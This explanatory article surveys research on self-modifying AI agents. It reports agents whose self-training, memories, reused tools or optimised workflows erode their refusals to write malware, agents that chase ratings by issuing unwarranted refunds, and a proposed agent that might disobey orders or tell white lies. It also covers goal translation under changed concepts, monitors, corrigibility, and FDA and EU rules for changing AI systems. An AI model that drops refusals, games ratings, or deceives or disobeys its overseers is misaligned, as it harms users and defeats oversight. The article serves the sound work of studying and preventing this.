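Composer picked up bad habits even though engineers ran its training, while some agents revise themselves as they work. (An agent here is a language model combined with software that lets it act, for instance by running code or sending email.) *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents that revise themselves stay safe. It uses "misevolution" for cases where an agent's improvements to itself cause harm that nobody intended.

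An agent here consists of a model's weights, a memory, a set of tools and a workflow (the order of steps it follows). After each task, an update rule revises one or more of these parts based on what the agent did and how well it scored. Designers choose the rule to raise performance, which does not ensure that the agent stays willing to refuse harmful requests.

Changing the weights is mainly parametric learning, though training can also give a network new features, as it did in clock arithmetic. The other three routes usually add to the agent's structure, since a stored memory, a new tool or an extra step is a new part. But one customer-service agent in the study kept a success rate in its memory for each action it could take. Revising that rate is parametric learning, even though the number is in a text file.

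| Route | Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Malware requests refused | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Weights | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Malware requests refused | 32.5% | 5.0% |
| Memory | Qwen3-Coder 480B | Malware requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow | Qwen2.5 72B | Malware requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Tools | Eight models | Unsafe results when reusing a tool | – | 65.5% |

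### Self-training on harmless problems

For the first route, Shao and colleagues examined four Qwen2.5 models that had trained themselves with Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model writes coding problems and solves them, and a program checks the answers. All four models improved at mathematics but became less safe on every test. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the share they handled safely fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. When the researchers repeated the training on two of the models and tested them every ten steps, safety declined gradually.

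They then checked the problems and solutions that the 7-billion-parameter coding model had generated for itself and found only ordinary, harmless programming. Filtering the data for dangerous content would therefore not have prevented the decline. They also trained the original model to imitate the correct solutions, without reinforcement learning. Its safe share on HarmBench fell from 70.5 to 52.25 percent, compared with a fall to 63.5 percent under the original method. Shao and colleagues suspect that pressure to perform well on tasks caused the decline, but both methods apply that pressure, so comparing them can't isolate its effect. The result also looks like catastrophic forgetting, because training on programming problems does nothing to preserve a model's refusals.

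SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen, trained on tasks of increasing difficulty that its own software generated. One test request was to put a horrific picture into a normal video to startle people on social media. The original agent refused, but the trained one opened an image editor and began the task. Across 140 risky cases, the share of unsafe actions it completed rose from 39.5 to 55.3 percent. Some of that increase reflects greater skill. In one example with a phishing website, the original agent had avoided acting unsafely only because it got stuck after clicking on a text box.

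*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) found a similar decline in three other small models under Absolute-Zero and a second self-training method. The models refused 96 to 99 percent of harmful requests at first and about 70 to 75 percent after 500 steps.

### Harmless memories

A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder worked on 50 software problems over three rounds and wrote down strategies that had succeeded. With these notes in its prompt and its weights unchanged, it refused 87 of 160 malware requests, down from 159, and successful attacks rose from one to 33. The other 40 answers were neither refusals nor successful attacks.

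An agent can also learn from its memory to chase good ratings. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with six past interactions and their outcomes. In one, a customer asks "What is your exchange policy?" and the agent issues a refund, because refunds had earned the best ratings. Without the memories, none of the seven models behaved unsafely. With them, in a run that people also graded, GPT-5 gave the fewest unsafe answers, 14 of 40, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the most, 39 of 40. The researchers designed the memories to mislead, so these figures measure how models respond to a bad memory, not how often one forms. In a simulation where the agent built up its own memory, it behaved stably for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund request, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as the way to please customers.

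In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on three sets of harmful tasks after the models had gathered memories from harmless tasks only. Safety declined in all 21 comparisons. For instance, the share of harmful browser tasks that GPT-4o carried out rose from 37 to 50 percent. The longer prompt alone might have caused this, so the researchers also tested the models with the memories replaced by extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38 percent, compared with 51 percent with the memories.

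They concluded that the memories contained instructions for getting things done but little about when to stop. But they also found that, among the household cases that had turned from safe to unsafe, 18 to 39 percent, depending on the model, did so mainly because a memory contained the correct output format, which let the agent finish a task it had previously failed.

### Reused tools and a workflow that looked harmless

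In the tool tests, eight models each received 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool. The second called for a similar tool, but in a situation where security mattered. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records. When the agent reused it on medical records, the tool left in the patients' ages and postal codes, which could identify them.

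The models produced unsafe results in 56 to 76 percent of the pairs. Sometimes the tool itself was faulty, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool carelessly. The test has no score for agents that solved the second task without a stored tool, so it can't show how much of the danger came from reuse. Agents were also told in the prompt that creating helpful tools would be rewarded.

Agents were worse at judging other people's code. Shao and colleagues made 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of popular software projects, then asked six models to package them as tools. The most cautious model refused 7.3 percent of the samples.

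The workflow test began with an agent that answered programming questions in a single step. A program called AFlow tried changes to the workflow for 20 rounds and kept the version that scored best on programming. That version wrote three answers and selected one. Accuracy rose from 81.6 to 93.3 percent, but the agent almost stopped refusing to write malware. In one case it rejected an answer that only simulated contacting an attacker's server and chose one that connected to it.

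A single attempt ended in refusal 36.3 percent of the time. If the three attempts were independent and the agent preferred any code to a refusal, it would refuse only when all three attempts failed to produce code. That would happen 0.363³, or 4.8 percent, of the time, close to the measured 5.6 percent. But attempts at the same request tend to agree, so this preference could explain at best part of the low refusal rate.

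### Newer models and a contrary result

Shanghai AI Laboratory, where several of the original researchers work, repeated the memory and tool experiments on 11 newer models (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*). The table below shows the share of unsafe answers in the memory test, averaged over the models. The last column gives the results with a warning added to the prompt.

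| Area | No memory | Misleading memory | Memory and warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

The sales cases are a poor test, since the models gave unsafe answers to about half of them even without any memory. Customer service shows the effect much more clearly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any of the four areas, but in experiments by Zhao and colleagues, harmless memories raised the share of harmful browser tasks it carried out from 17 percent to 23 percent.

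In the repeated tool tests, agents produced unsafe results 24 to 56 percent of the time when they reused their own tools, and they accepted 82 to 95 percent of the malicious projects. The February report gives agents a score of zero before they changed themselves, but an agent that has not stored or downloaded a tool cannot fail these tests.

In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) object that the 2025 study compared average scores without showing that particular failures came from the agent's changes to itself. They therefore ran each test on a changed agent and an unchanged copy. The agents were personal assistants that could revise their instructions, memory procedures or tools, and they ran on Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna. In the final tests, the changed agents failed 43.9 percent of the time and the unchanged ones never failed. This difference is partly a result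 of how the tests were chosen, because the researchers had searched for tasks on which only the changed agent failed.

Across every version of the tasks tried, the changed agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 times (32 percent) and the unchanged ones 833 times (24 percent). Only the changed agent failed in 514 cases, and only the unchanged one in 242. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but it is far smaller than the headline figure. These studies establish that self-modification can make many kinds of agent less safe. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens in ordinary use, because even this wider set came from a search for failures.

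In one experiment, however, an agent that modified itself became harder to attack. Agents built with OpenClaw, a popular open-source program, spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could rewrite the file that holds their core instructions. The researchers gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tried 30 attacks on each, using instructions hidden in web pages. Successful attacks fell from 16 to 10 for the weakest model, from 7 to 4 for DeepSeek-V3.2, and by one for each of the other two. Security was an unusually common topic on Moltbook at the time, and 34 of the 100 most popular posts were about safety awareness. The agent probably became more careful because of what it read, so the result depends on the reading material as well as on the ability to self-modify.

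### How much the remedies recovered

Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy for each route except the agents' own tools.

| Remedy | Measure | Original agent | After changes | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training after self-training | HarmBench requests handled safely | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Telling the agent that memories are only references | Malware requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
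| Safety instruction in the step that selects an answer | Malware requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Instruction to check outside code | Malicious projects refused (Qwen3-235B) | – | 7.3% | 69.0% |

Safety training taught the model to prefer the safer response in each of 1,000 pairs. It recovered 13 of the 18 HarmBench requests that the model had stopped handling safely, but the gain is small enough that another set of requests might have given a different result. The researchers applied it once, after all the self-training, so they don't know whether another round of self-training would have undone it. The memory instruction recovered just over a quarter of the lost refusals and did not reduce the agent's score on software problems. The workflow instruction recovered slightly less than a quarter.

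The researchers propose scanning tools that agents write themselves for known flaws before storing them, then having a second model check them again whenever the agent reuses them in a new setting. They didn't test this. The February report tested only a reminder that tools may be unsafe, which lowered the average rate of unsafe reuse across ten models from 43 to 35 percent. For outside code, the same reminder cut Gemini 3 Pro's acceptance of malicious projects from 95 to 3 percent, but Seed-OSS's rate stayed at 89 percent.

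Storing examples of refusals in memory also helps, but Zhao and colleagues found that agents with such memories did worse on harmless tasks because they refused too often.

Liu, Fu and Ho protect refusals during self-training instead of repairing them afterwards. They first estimate how much each of a model's internal features contributes to refusing harmful requests, and select fewer than 2 percent of them. Training then maximises

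task performance − λ × change in the selected features,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They report that this preserved safety better than rewarding safe answers did, with little loss of ability. The method covers only the behaviour used to select the features, so a model that reliably refuses to write malware could still learn to hand out refunds.

### Inspecting and undoing each kind of change

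Changes to a model's weights are the hardest to inspect, because nobody can tell from the numbers that the model has stopped refusing requests it used to refuse. Developers have to test for this. They can restore a saved copy of the old weights, but that also discards anything useful the model has learned since.

A person can delete memories one at a time, but first has to find the one causing the problem. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, every memory came from a harmless task, and safety got worse as the agent retrieved more of them at once. A reviewer who approved each memory separately would have missed the problem.

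A tool can also be unsafe even if its code looks fine, because its safety depends on where the agent uses it. The tool that removed names and phone numbers did its first job correctly. Das and colleagues built a monitor that checks an agent's reasoning for signs of risk. It caught about 90 percent of harmful outputs when the agent had changed its instructions or memory, but only 55 percent when it had changed its tools, because the reasoning can be harmless when the fault is in the code.

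A workflow is usually short enough to read in full and easy to restore. But a reviewer would have had little reason to object to AFlow's workflow, which generates three answers and chooses between them, so workflows need safety tests too.

Undoing a change gets harder once an agent has built on it. If an agent writes a tool based on a bad memory, deleting the memory leaves the tool in place. OpenClaw agents spread what they learn across six kinds of storage, including notes, logs, code and their core instructions. Shao and colleagues recommend a permanent log of every self-modification, saved versions known to be safe, and safety tests before a change takes effect. Such a log would help to trace changes that stem from a bad update. But *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, found little evidence on repairing those changes or on whether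 repairs last once the agent starts adapting again.

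## What happens to an agent's goals when its concepts change

The agents in the last section became less safe even though terms like "malware" and "refund" kept their meaning. Structural learning adds another risk. If an agent replaces the concepts its designers used to state its goal, the goal may no longer have a clear meaning.

When an agent adopts a new model of the world, its goal may be defined in terms of things the new model doesn't contain. Peter de Blanc calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), where an ontology is the set of states or objects that a model contains. He imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers define by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, and its new model may not refer to atoms. It now predicts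 the world better than before, but it can't work out which outcomes its goal favours.

Designers can avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, which stay the same whatever model it uses. For example, the game player AXIOM aims for points. But de Blanc objects that a reward signal only stands in for the changes in the world that designers care about, and an agent might learn to manipulate the signal. He therefore looked for a way to carry a goal about the world from one model to another.

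### De Blanc's method

The method has four steps:

1. Describe the old and new models as finite sets of states. For each action, a table T gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another table, A, gives the probability of each observation in each state.
2. Look for two probabilistic mappings. One, φ, turns each new state into a spread of probability over the old states. The other, ψ, turns each old state into a spread over the new ones.
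3. Choose the mappings that let each model stand in for the other as well as possible.
4. Give each new state the average utility of the old states it maps to, weighted by φ.

For the third step, the program minimises the total mismatch

Σ [D(T₁ ‖ ψT₀φ) + D(T₀ ‖ φT₁ψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ),

where 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one, the sum runs over the actions, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over all starting states. The expression ψT₀φ means translating a new state into the old model, predicting the result of the action there, and translating the result back. (The paper's printed formula has an extra mapping in the last two terms, which fits neither its text nor the sizes of the tables.)

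De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. A program started from random mappings and improved them step by step. The best result of ten runs was:

| New square | Matching old squares | Inherited utility |
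|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent should therefore still go to the right end, as most people would expect.

The two models don't match perfectly. If the agent is on new square 3 and moves right, it reaches new square 4. In the old model, it starts on square 2 or 3 with about equal probability and ends on 3 or 4. Old square 3 translates back into new square 4 with a probability of 0.715, and old square 4 translates into new square 5. The old model therefore gives the true result a probability of 0.503 × 0.715, or 0.36. The mismatch doesn't affect the agent's goal, because the right ends of the two corridors map cleanly onto each other. If the goal had been to stand on old square 2, the new middle square would have had a utility of about 0.5.

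De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes the agent's sensors and possible actions never change.

### How an inherited value can go wrong

The mapping depends only on how states behave, but states that behave alike can differ greatly in value. An invented example, which is not from de Blanc's paper, shows the danger. A health agent sorts people into "well", with a utility of 1, and "ill", with a utility of 0. It then adds a third state to its model, "infected without symptoms". People in this state go to work and feel fine, though some of them later fall ill. Suppose the new state behaves 70 percent like "well" and 30 percent like "ill". It inherits a value of

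0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

The designers might set the value near 0, say 0.05, because these people can infect others without knowing it. Suppose the agent has to choose between two drugs for ill patients. One cures half of them and does nothing for the rest. The other removes everybody's symptoms but leaves them infected.

| Drug | Average utility with the inherited value | Average utility with the designers' value |
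|---|---|---|
| Cures half of the patients | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hides the symptoms of all patients | 0.7 | 0.05 |

The agent chooses the drug that hides the symptoms. The agent knows that the person is infected, but the method uses the 0.7, which measures how much two states resemble each other, as if it were the probability that the person is well. Designers could easily miss the error, because the agent still treats people who are plainly well or plainly ill as it did before.

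Thomas Colthurst (2013) objected that a translated goal can be mathematically sound and still not be the right one. In his example, a robot values positions on a line from 0 to 9, the higher the better, and then discovers that there are 100 positions. If each block of ten new positions maps to one old position, 40 and 49 are both worth 4, so the robot has no reason to move from 40 to 49. A reader replied that de Blanc's mappings are probabilistic and can smooth out such steps. The corridor example shows this smoothing. If its four old squares were worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, the five new ones would be worth 1, 2, 2.5, 3 and 4.

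Smoothing doesn't help the health agent, whose 0.7 is already an average. Colthurst's own remedy is to give an agent "meta-preferences", rules for extending its values to new states. A rule might favour simple utility functions or similar values for neighbouring states. The agent would then choose the utility function that best fits these rules while agreeing, on average, with the old one. A rule to count the danger to other people would lower the value of symptomless infection, but the designers would have to think of the rule before they knew such infections existed.

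Colthurst also points out that the evidence for a new model usually suggests how to connect it to the old one. For example, a laboratory test that finds the same virus in people with and without symptoms would link the new state to "ill" because they share a cause, regardless of any similarities in behaviour.

### When one concept becomes two

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that if something we value turns out to be made of something else, we should by default value what it is made of in the same way. A person who values warmth should go on valuing it after learning that heat is the disordered motion of particles. The rule is harder to apply if she had counted the heat of a fire and the heat of a chili pepper as the same valuable thing. When she learns that they are different, she has to decide whether both keep their value.

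Decisions about how to redefine a concept can settle moral questions that nobody has considered. The article *ontology identification* describes an agent whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms that are each bonded to four others. When the agent learns about atomic nuclei, it could redefine carbon as any atom with six protons. It must then decide whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than the common form, still counts. The article compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. If we redefine "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities, the new definition answers that question, even if we didn't intend it to.

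The same article describes what might happen if the agent couldn't adopt the new physics. If its hypothesis space contained only worlds made of indivisible atoms, it might explain quantum experiments by supposing that a giant computer, itself made of atoms, was simulating them. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the imagined world outside the simulation. According to the article, real agents are likely to run into trouble long before they discover new physics, because they may find a more efficient way to represent diamonds at any time.

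People seem to cope, at least in part, when their concepts change. In the online discussion *which values are stable under ontology*, one commenter observes that we didn't stop valuing people when we learned they are made of atoms. Another replies that he would probably change his values a great deal if he came to believe everything is physical.

An agent could ask its programmers about doubtful cases, though its concept of a programmer might also need translating into its new concepts. One participant in *implications of automated ontology identification*, another online discussion, suggests leaving some cases undecided, such as whether a diamond survives being taken apart and put back together. But an agent may have to act before anyone has decided them.

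*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) proposes a way to act under this kind of uncertainty. The agent treats the goal its designers wrote as evidence of what they wanted, and assigns probabilities to the goals they might have had in mind. It then plans cautiously, which it can do by choosing the plan with the best worst case, as *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) explains. In a small simulated world, a designer wrote a reward for a robot without thinking of lava, which was absent from the training world. The robot avoided lava when it later encountered it, even in versions where it had only raw observations and no lava detector.

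If the health agent thought that symptomless infection might be worth anything from 0.05 to 0.7, the worst case for the drug that hides symptoms would be 0.05, so the agent would choose the drug that cures half of the patients. But a cautious agent will also avoid new things that are harmless or useful.

### Concepts that are sure to translate

Some concepts are safer to use in a goal than others. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents that make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different hidden concepts. Each agent's concepts account for every connection between the two parts. The paper proves that one agent's concept is guaranteed to have a counterpart in the other's model only if each part alone is enough to determine it. This is because the other agent's only concept might be a complete description of one part, which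 would leave out anything that part doesn't determine.

The temperature of a gas approximately meets the condition. We can measure it from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once we know it, the details of one portion give us almost no further information about a distant one. The concept "well" doesn't meet the condition if the two parts are how a person feels and the result of a blood test, because someone with a symptomless infection feels well while the test shows the infection.

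The guarantee is limited because the old and new models share no such concept for many parts of the world, and agents often change models because the new one makes different predictions. An agent still has to find the translation. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines one kind of translation as a linear function that turns one model's description of the world into another's. Such a function can merge two new categories into an old one, but it can't split an old category, since a function can't give two different outputs for the same input.

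### Learning people's preferences along with the world

In a 2024 proposal that they later revised, Da Costa and colleagues suggested that an agent should learn what people prefer as part of learning the structure of the world. The agent's goal would then refer to the preferences of the people around it, and designers wouldn't have to list which states are good.

The proposal uses active inference, which represents an agent's preferences as a probability distribution that gives preferred outcomes high probability. *Math for AI safety* (2026) shows how to convert this distribution into utilities by taking the natural logarithm of each probability. An outcome with a probability of 0.9 in this distribution has a utility of −0.11, and one with a probability of 0.1 has a utility of −2.30.

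Da Costa and colleagues define a person's well-being as the log probability that the person's model assigns to what happens to them, and harm as the negative of that number. An agent is aligned with a person if its actions have a high probability under that person's model. These definitions make sense only if the model represents how the person thinks things should go, since an unexpected gift would otherwise count as harm. They also note that a motionless rock is aligned in this sense but doesn't help anyone.

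The agent has to infer each person's model from what the person sees and does. It can start by assuming that the person's model is like its own. If that fails, it has to learn a different structure, and it compares candidate structures by their model evidence. Researchers in computational psychiatry already compare models this way to find the one that best explains a patient's choices.

### How caution enters

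An active inference agent chooses the action with the lowest expected free energy, which is

risk + ambiguity.

Risk is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the outcomes the agent predicts from the outcomes it prefers. It rises steeply when an action is likely to lead to an outcome the agent considers very undesirable. Ambiguity is how uncertain the agent would be about its observations even if it knew the true state of the world.

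Suppose a medical assistant assigns a preferred probability of 0.99 to "no harm" and 0.01 to "harm". It has three options. The patient's reports are more reliable if the assistant asks questions first.

| Action | Chance of harm | Reports that are correct | Risk | Ambiguity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat at once | 10% | 50% | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Ask, then treat | 10% | 95% | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
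| Ask, then use a stronger drug | 50% | 95% | 1.61 | 0.20 | 1.81 |

The assistant asks first and avoids the stronger drug. Da Costa and colleagues hope for agents that behave this way, curious about people and careful with them. But the assistant calculates both terms from its current model. Before it has a category for symptomless infection, it treats "I feel fine" as clear evidence that a person is well, so it doesn't ask more questions.

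### A sketch of Asimov's laws

To illustrate the proposal, Da Costa and colleagues express Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics in mathematical form. The first law forbids a robot from harming a human or letting one come to harm through inaction. The second requires it to obey humans, and the third requires it to protect itself, except where either would conflict with an earlier law.

Only the first law is built in. The agent's preferences concern only the person's level of harm, and the preferred probability falls exponentially as harm rises. The agent then chooses actions by the sum of risk and ambiguity, as before. This requires a good model of the person, predictions of how each action would affect their harm, and a period over which to count the harm. By default, that period is the person's own planning horizon, so the agent might not protect someone from a danger they can't foresee.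 With several people, the designers must decide how to combine their levels of harm. Da Costa and colleagues suggest treating everyone equally and independently as one possibility, but regard the choice as an ethical and social question.

The agent is supposed to learn the other two laws from the first, because disobeying people tends to harm them in the sense defined above, and an agent that no longer exists can't prevent harm. But it would disobey an order if it judged that the person would be better off, even if the person didn't know it, and it might also tell white lies. Da Costa and colleagues therefore want to limit what such agents can do until they understand people's interests better than people do. It is hard to see how anyone would show that an agent had reached that point.

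All this is a research plan, and no experiment has tested the alignment part. Da Costa and colleagues write that nobody has yet developed structure-learning agents that can represent other agents with different models. AXIOM shows that structural learning can work in simple games, but it has no model of people or their preferences.

### What behaviour leaves open

A smoker who says she wants to quit but keeps smoking may have a strong wish to quit and little self-control, or she may prefer to smoke and say otherwise to please her family. Her behaviour fits both explanations. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem, which is a serious objection to selecting models of people by accuracy and simplicity. Da Costa and colleagues propose letting the agent ask questions and giving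 it some basic knowledge about people. The built-in knowledge would rule out some explanations, but the designers have to choose it correctly, and the answers to the agent's questions are more behaviour it has to interpret.

An agent can also restructure its inferred model of a person, for instance by Bayesian model reduction. A person may care deeply about something that has never come up, such as how doctors should treat her if she is unconscious. The agent could drop the distinction between treatments she would accept and treatments she would refuse, because it had never helped to predict anything. It could add the distinction again once her behaviour revealed it, but in this case it would need the distinction while she was unconscious and unable to reveal it.

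Designers might try to catch such changes by asking the agent what it believes, but they would need it to answer honestly. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that feedback on behaviour can't guarantee honesty if the training method has no preference between equally capable agents. Suppose an engineer trains an AI to judge whether code is correct, and every label the engineer gives is right. The AI may learn to report whether the code is correct, or to predict what the engineer would say. The two give the same answers until the AI meets a bug that the engineer would miss. The proof assumes that the AI and the people use the same variables. It leaves open what an honest answer would be if a question concerned something with no counterpart in the AI's model.

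### Understanding people without caring about them

An agent that predicts people well can use that knowledge to deceive them, as Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) tested the difference between predicting others and caring about them in a simulation of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each agent weights its own expected payoff by 1 − λ and its partner's by λ.

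If an agent expects its partner to cooperate with probability p, cooperating is better than defecting by

5λ − p − 1.

With λ at 0, this is negative for every value of p, so learning to predict the partner better can't make cooperation worthwhile. In the simulation, pairs of agents that learned about each other but had no concern for each other cooperated in 0 percent of rounds. With λ at 0.6, both agents cooperated in 95 percent of rounds. But an agent with that much concern also kept cooperating with a selfish partner, and earned about 5 points less per round than the partner did.

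Albarracin and colleagues set their agents' level of concern for others by hand, and the agents' models had a fixed structure. The experiment therefore supports the objection that good prediction isn't enough, but it doesn't show whether concern for others would survive a change of concepts.

A wrongly inherited value would do less damage if the agent let people correct it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proves that designers can convert any goal of a certain basic kind into one that accepts later updates. Under a further condition, the agent otherwise acts as it would have with the original goal. This would let designers change the health agent's 0.7 to 0.05, but only if somebody checked the value when the new category appeared.

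## Rules for approving changes to medical and high-risk AI systems

Medical regulators already separate changes a developer may plan in advance from changes that need a new review. In the United States, a manufacturer must normally apply again to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025), in *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, report that approval of some AI devices takes more than a year, which is too slow for a program that needs retraining every few months. Most manufacturers therefore don't let their products learn. According to *AEGIS*, a proposal for overseeing adaptive medical AI, devices on the market are generally locked, meaning they don't change after approval.

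### The American change plan

A 2022 law lets manufacturers include a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes, when they seek approval for a device (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*). If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

The current guidance for AI devices is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). FDA lists it as final, and the insurer Medmarc still treated it as current in *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (September 2026). The FDA guidance recommends the same three parts for a plan as the December 2024 edition, which explains them at length with invented examples. The guidance isn't binding, but manufacturers have to follow a plan once FDA has authorised it. If they don't, FDA can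 seize the device or go to court.

The description of modifications lists the planned changes. FDA wants these to be few, specific, and testable by the manufacturer. The manufacturer states how each change should affect performance, how often updates will come, and whether every hospital will get the same version. Suitable changes include retraining for better accuracy, accepting new inputs or equipment, and adapting the device to a subgroup of the patients it already covers. FDA will also consider changes that software makes automatically, but regards them as more complex and suggests limiting how far they can go.

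The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It sets the passing score in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data. If a retrained model fails, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the model, as *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) notes. Changing the methods can also require a new review, as in one of FDA's examples, where a manufacturer retrains ventilator software as planned but has to use a different reference standard (the method that establishes the right answer).

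The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. It should cover harms the planned tests might miss, since the self-modifying agents described earlier became less safe even as their task scores improved.

In an FDA example, software examines chest X-rays and moves those that likely show a misplaced feeding tube to the front of the radiologist's queue. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain it to catch more misplaced tubes and to extend its use to more X-ray machines. The manufacturer makes both changes according to the protocol, so it needs no new review. It then trains the software on the same images to detect a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The new function is as accurate as the old one, but the manufacturer needs a new review because the plan didn't include it.

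Listing the pneumothorax in the plan would probably not have helped. Changes under a plan must keep the device's intended use, and FDA thinks most changes to the indications for use (the conditions and patients a device is for) would be hard to assess in advance. According to Medmarc, FDA's draft guidance for other devices includes an exception that would let some manufacturers use a plan to add a genetic variant to a product's label. This adds a category, but presumably one the manufacturer can name and test for.

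Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (scarring of the lungs with no known cause), has already changed under such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the accuracy targets set for the original on patients who were not in the training data. It also had to do no worse than the old version in subgroups of patients.

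### The European rule for systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act applies to high-risk systems in medicine and many other fields, including hiring, education and policing. Before it can be sold, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 of the Act requires a new assessment after any later "substantial modification".

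*Update Opacity* (2026) describes two kinds of substantial change. The first alters the purpose for which the system was assessed, such as by turning a tool that advises people into one that decides for them. The second is a change that affects compliance with the Act and that the provider (the company responsible for the system) did not plan in the initial assessment.

Article 43 makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale. A change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, which explains the purpose of the rule, adds that the change must have been part of the original assessment. It describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That wording more easily fits a system that improves at its existing task than one that gives itself a new task.

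*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description must be. The Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on substantial modifications, and the Commission was still working on them when the think tank CERRE published *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* in June 2026.

Medical AI must also comply with European device law. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* finds it unclear how the two sets of rules fit together for devices that keep learning. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the cost of repeated assessments often leads manufacturers to sell devices that don't learn. The reform would add change plans like the American ones to device law, but only for changes that the manufacturer can foresee when applying.

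Article 15 of the AI Act also covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect the data it later receives. If a system keeps learning, its provider must design it to remove this risk or reduce it as far as possible, and must take measures against any loops that remain.

These rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed them. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives the new dates:

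| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Classified by use, such as hiring or policing | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |

### Moving a threshold

Suppose a program looks for one eye disease in photographs of the retina. It gives each photograph a score and refers the patient to a specialist if the score is at least 45. Healthy people's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 30, sick people's scores follow one with a mean of 60, and both curves have a standard deviation of 10. The program therefore catches 93.3 percent of sick people and clears 93.3 percent of healthy ones.

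Some clinics then buy a new camera that lowers every score by five points. With the old threshold, the program now catches only 84.1 percent of sick people there, although nobody has changed it. A regulator might not notice. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events can't detect gradual declines, because they don't count as reportable events. Lowering the threshold to 40 in these clinics restores the original accuracy.

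A developer could specify this change in a plan before the first sale. The plan might allow any threshold between 35 and 50, provided it is estimated on one group of patients and tested on another. In the test, the program might have to identify at least 90 of 100 sick people and meet a similar requirement for healthy people.

A regulator can calculate how often the test would give the wrong answer. A threshold that actually detects 93.3 percent of sick people would fail the test about 7 percent of the time, and one that detects 84.1 percent would pass about 6.5 percent of the time. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* suggests that developers state in advance how often retraining is likely to fail to meet its criteria. Neither regime explicitly requires this.

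Both regimes could approve the change in advance. The FDA could authorise it as a planned improvement in performance within the same intended use. Under the AI Act, the provider could describe it in the technical documentation, and it would not count as a substantial modification.

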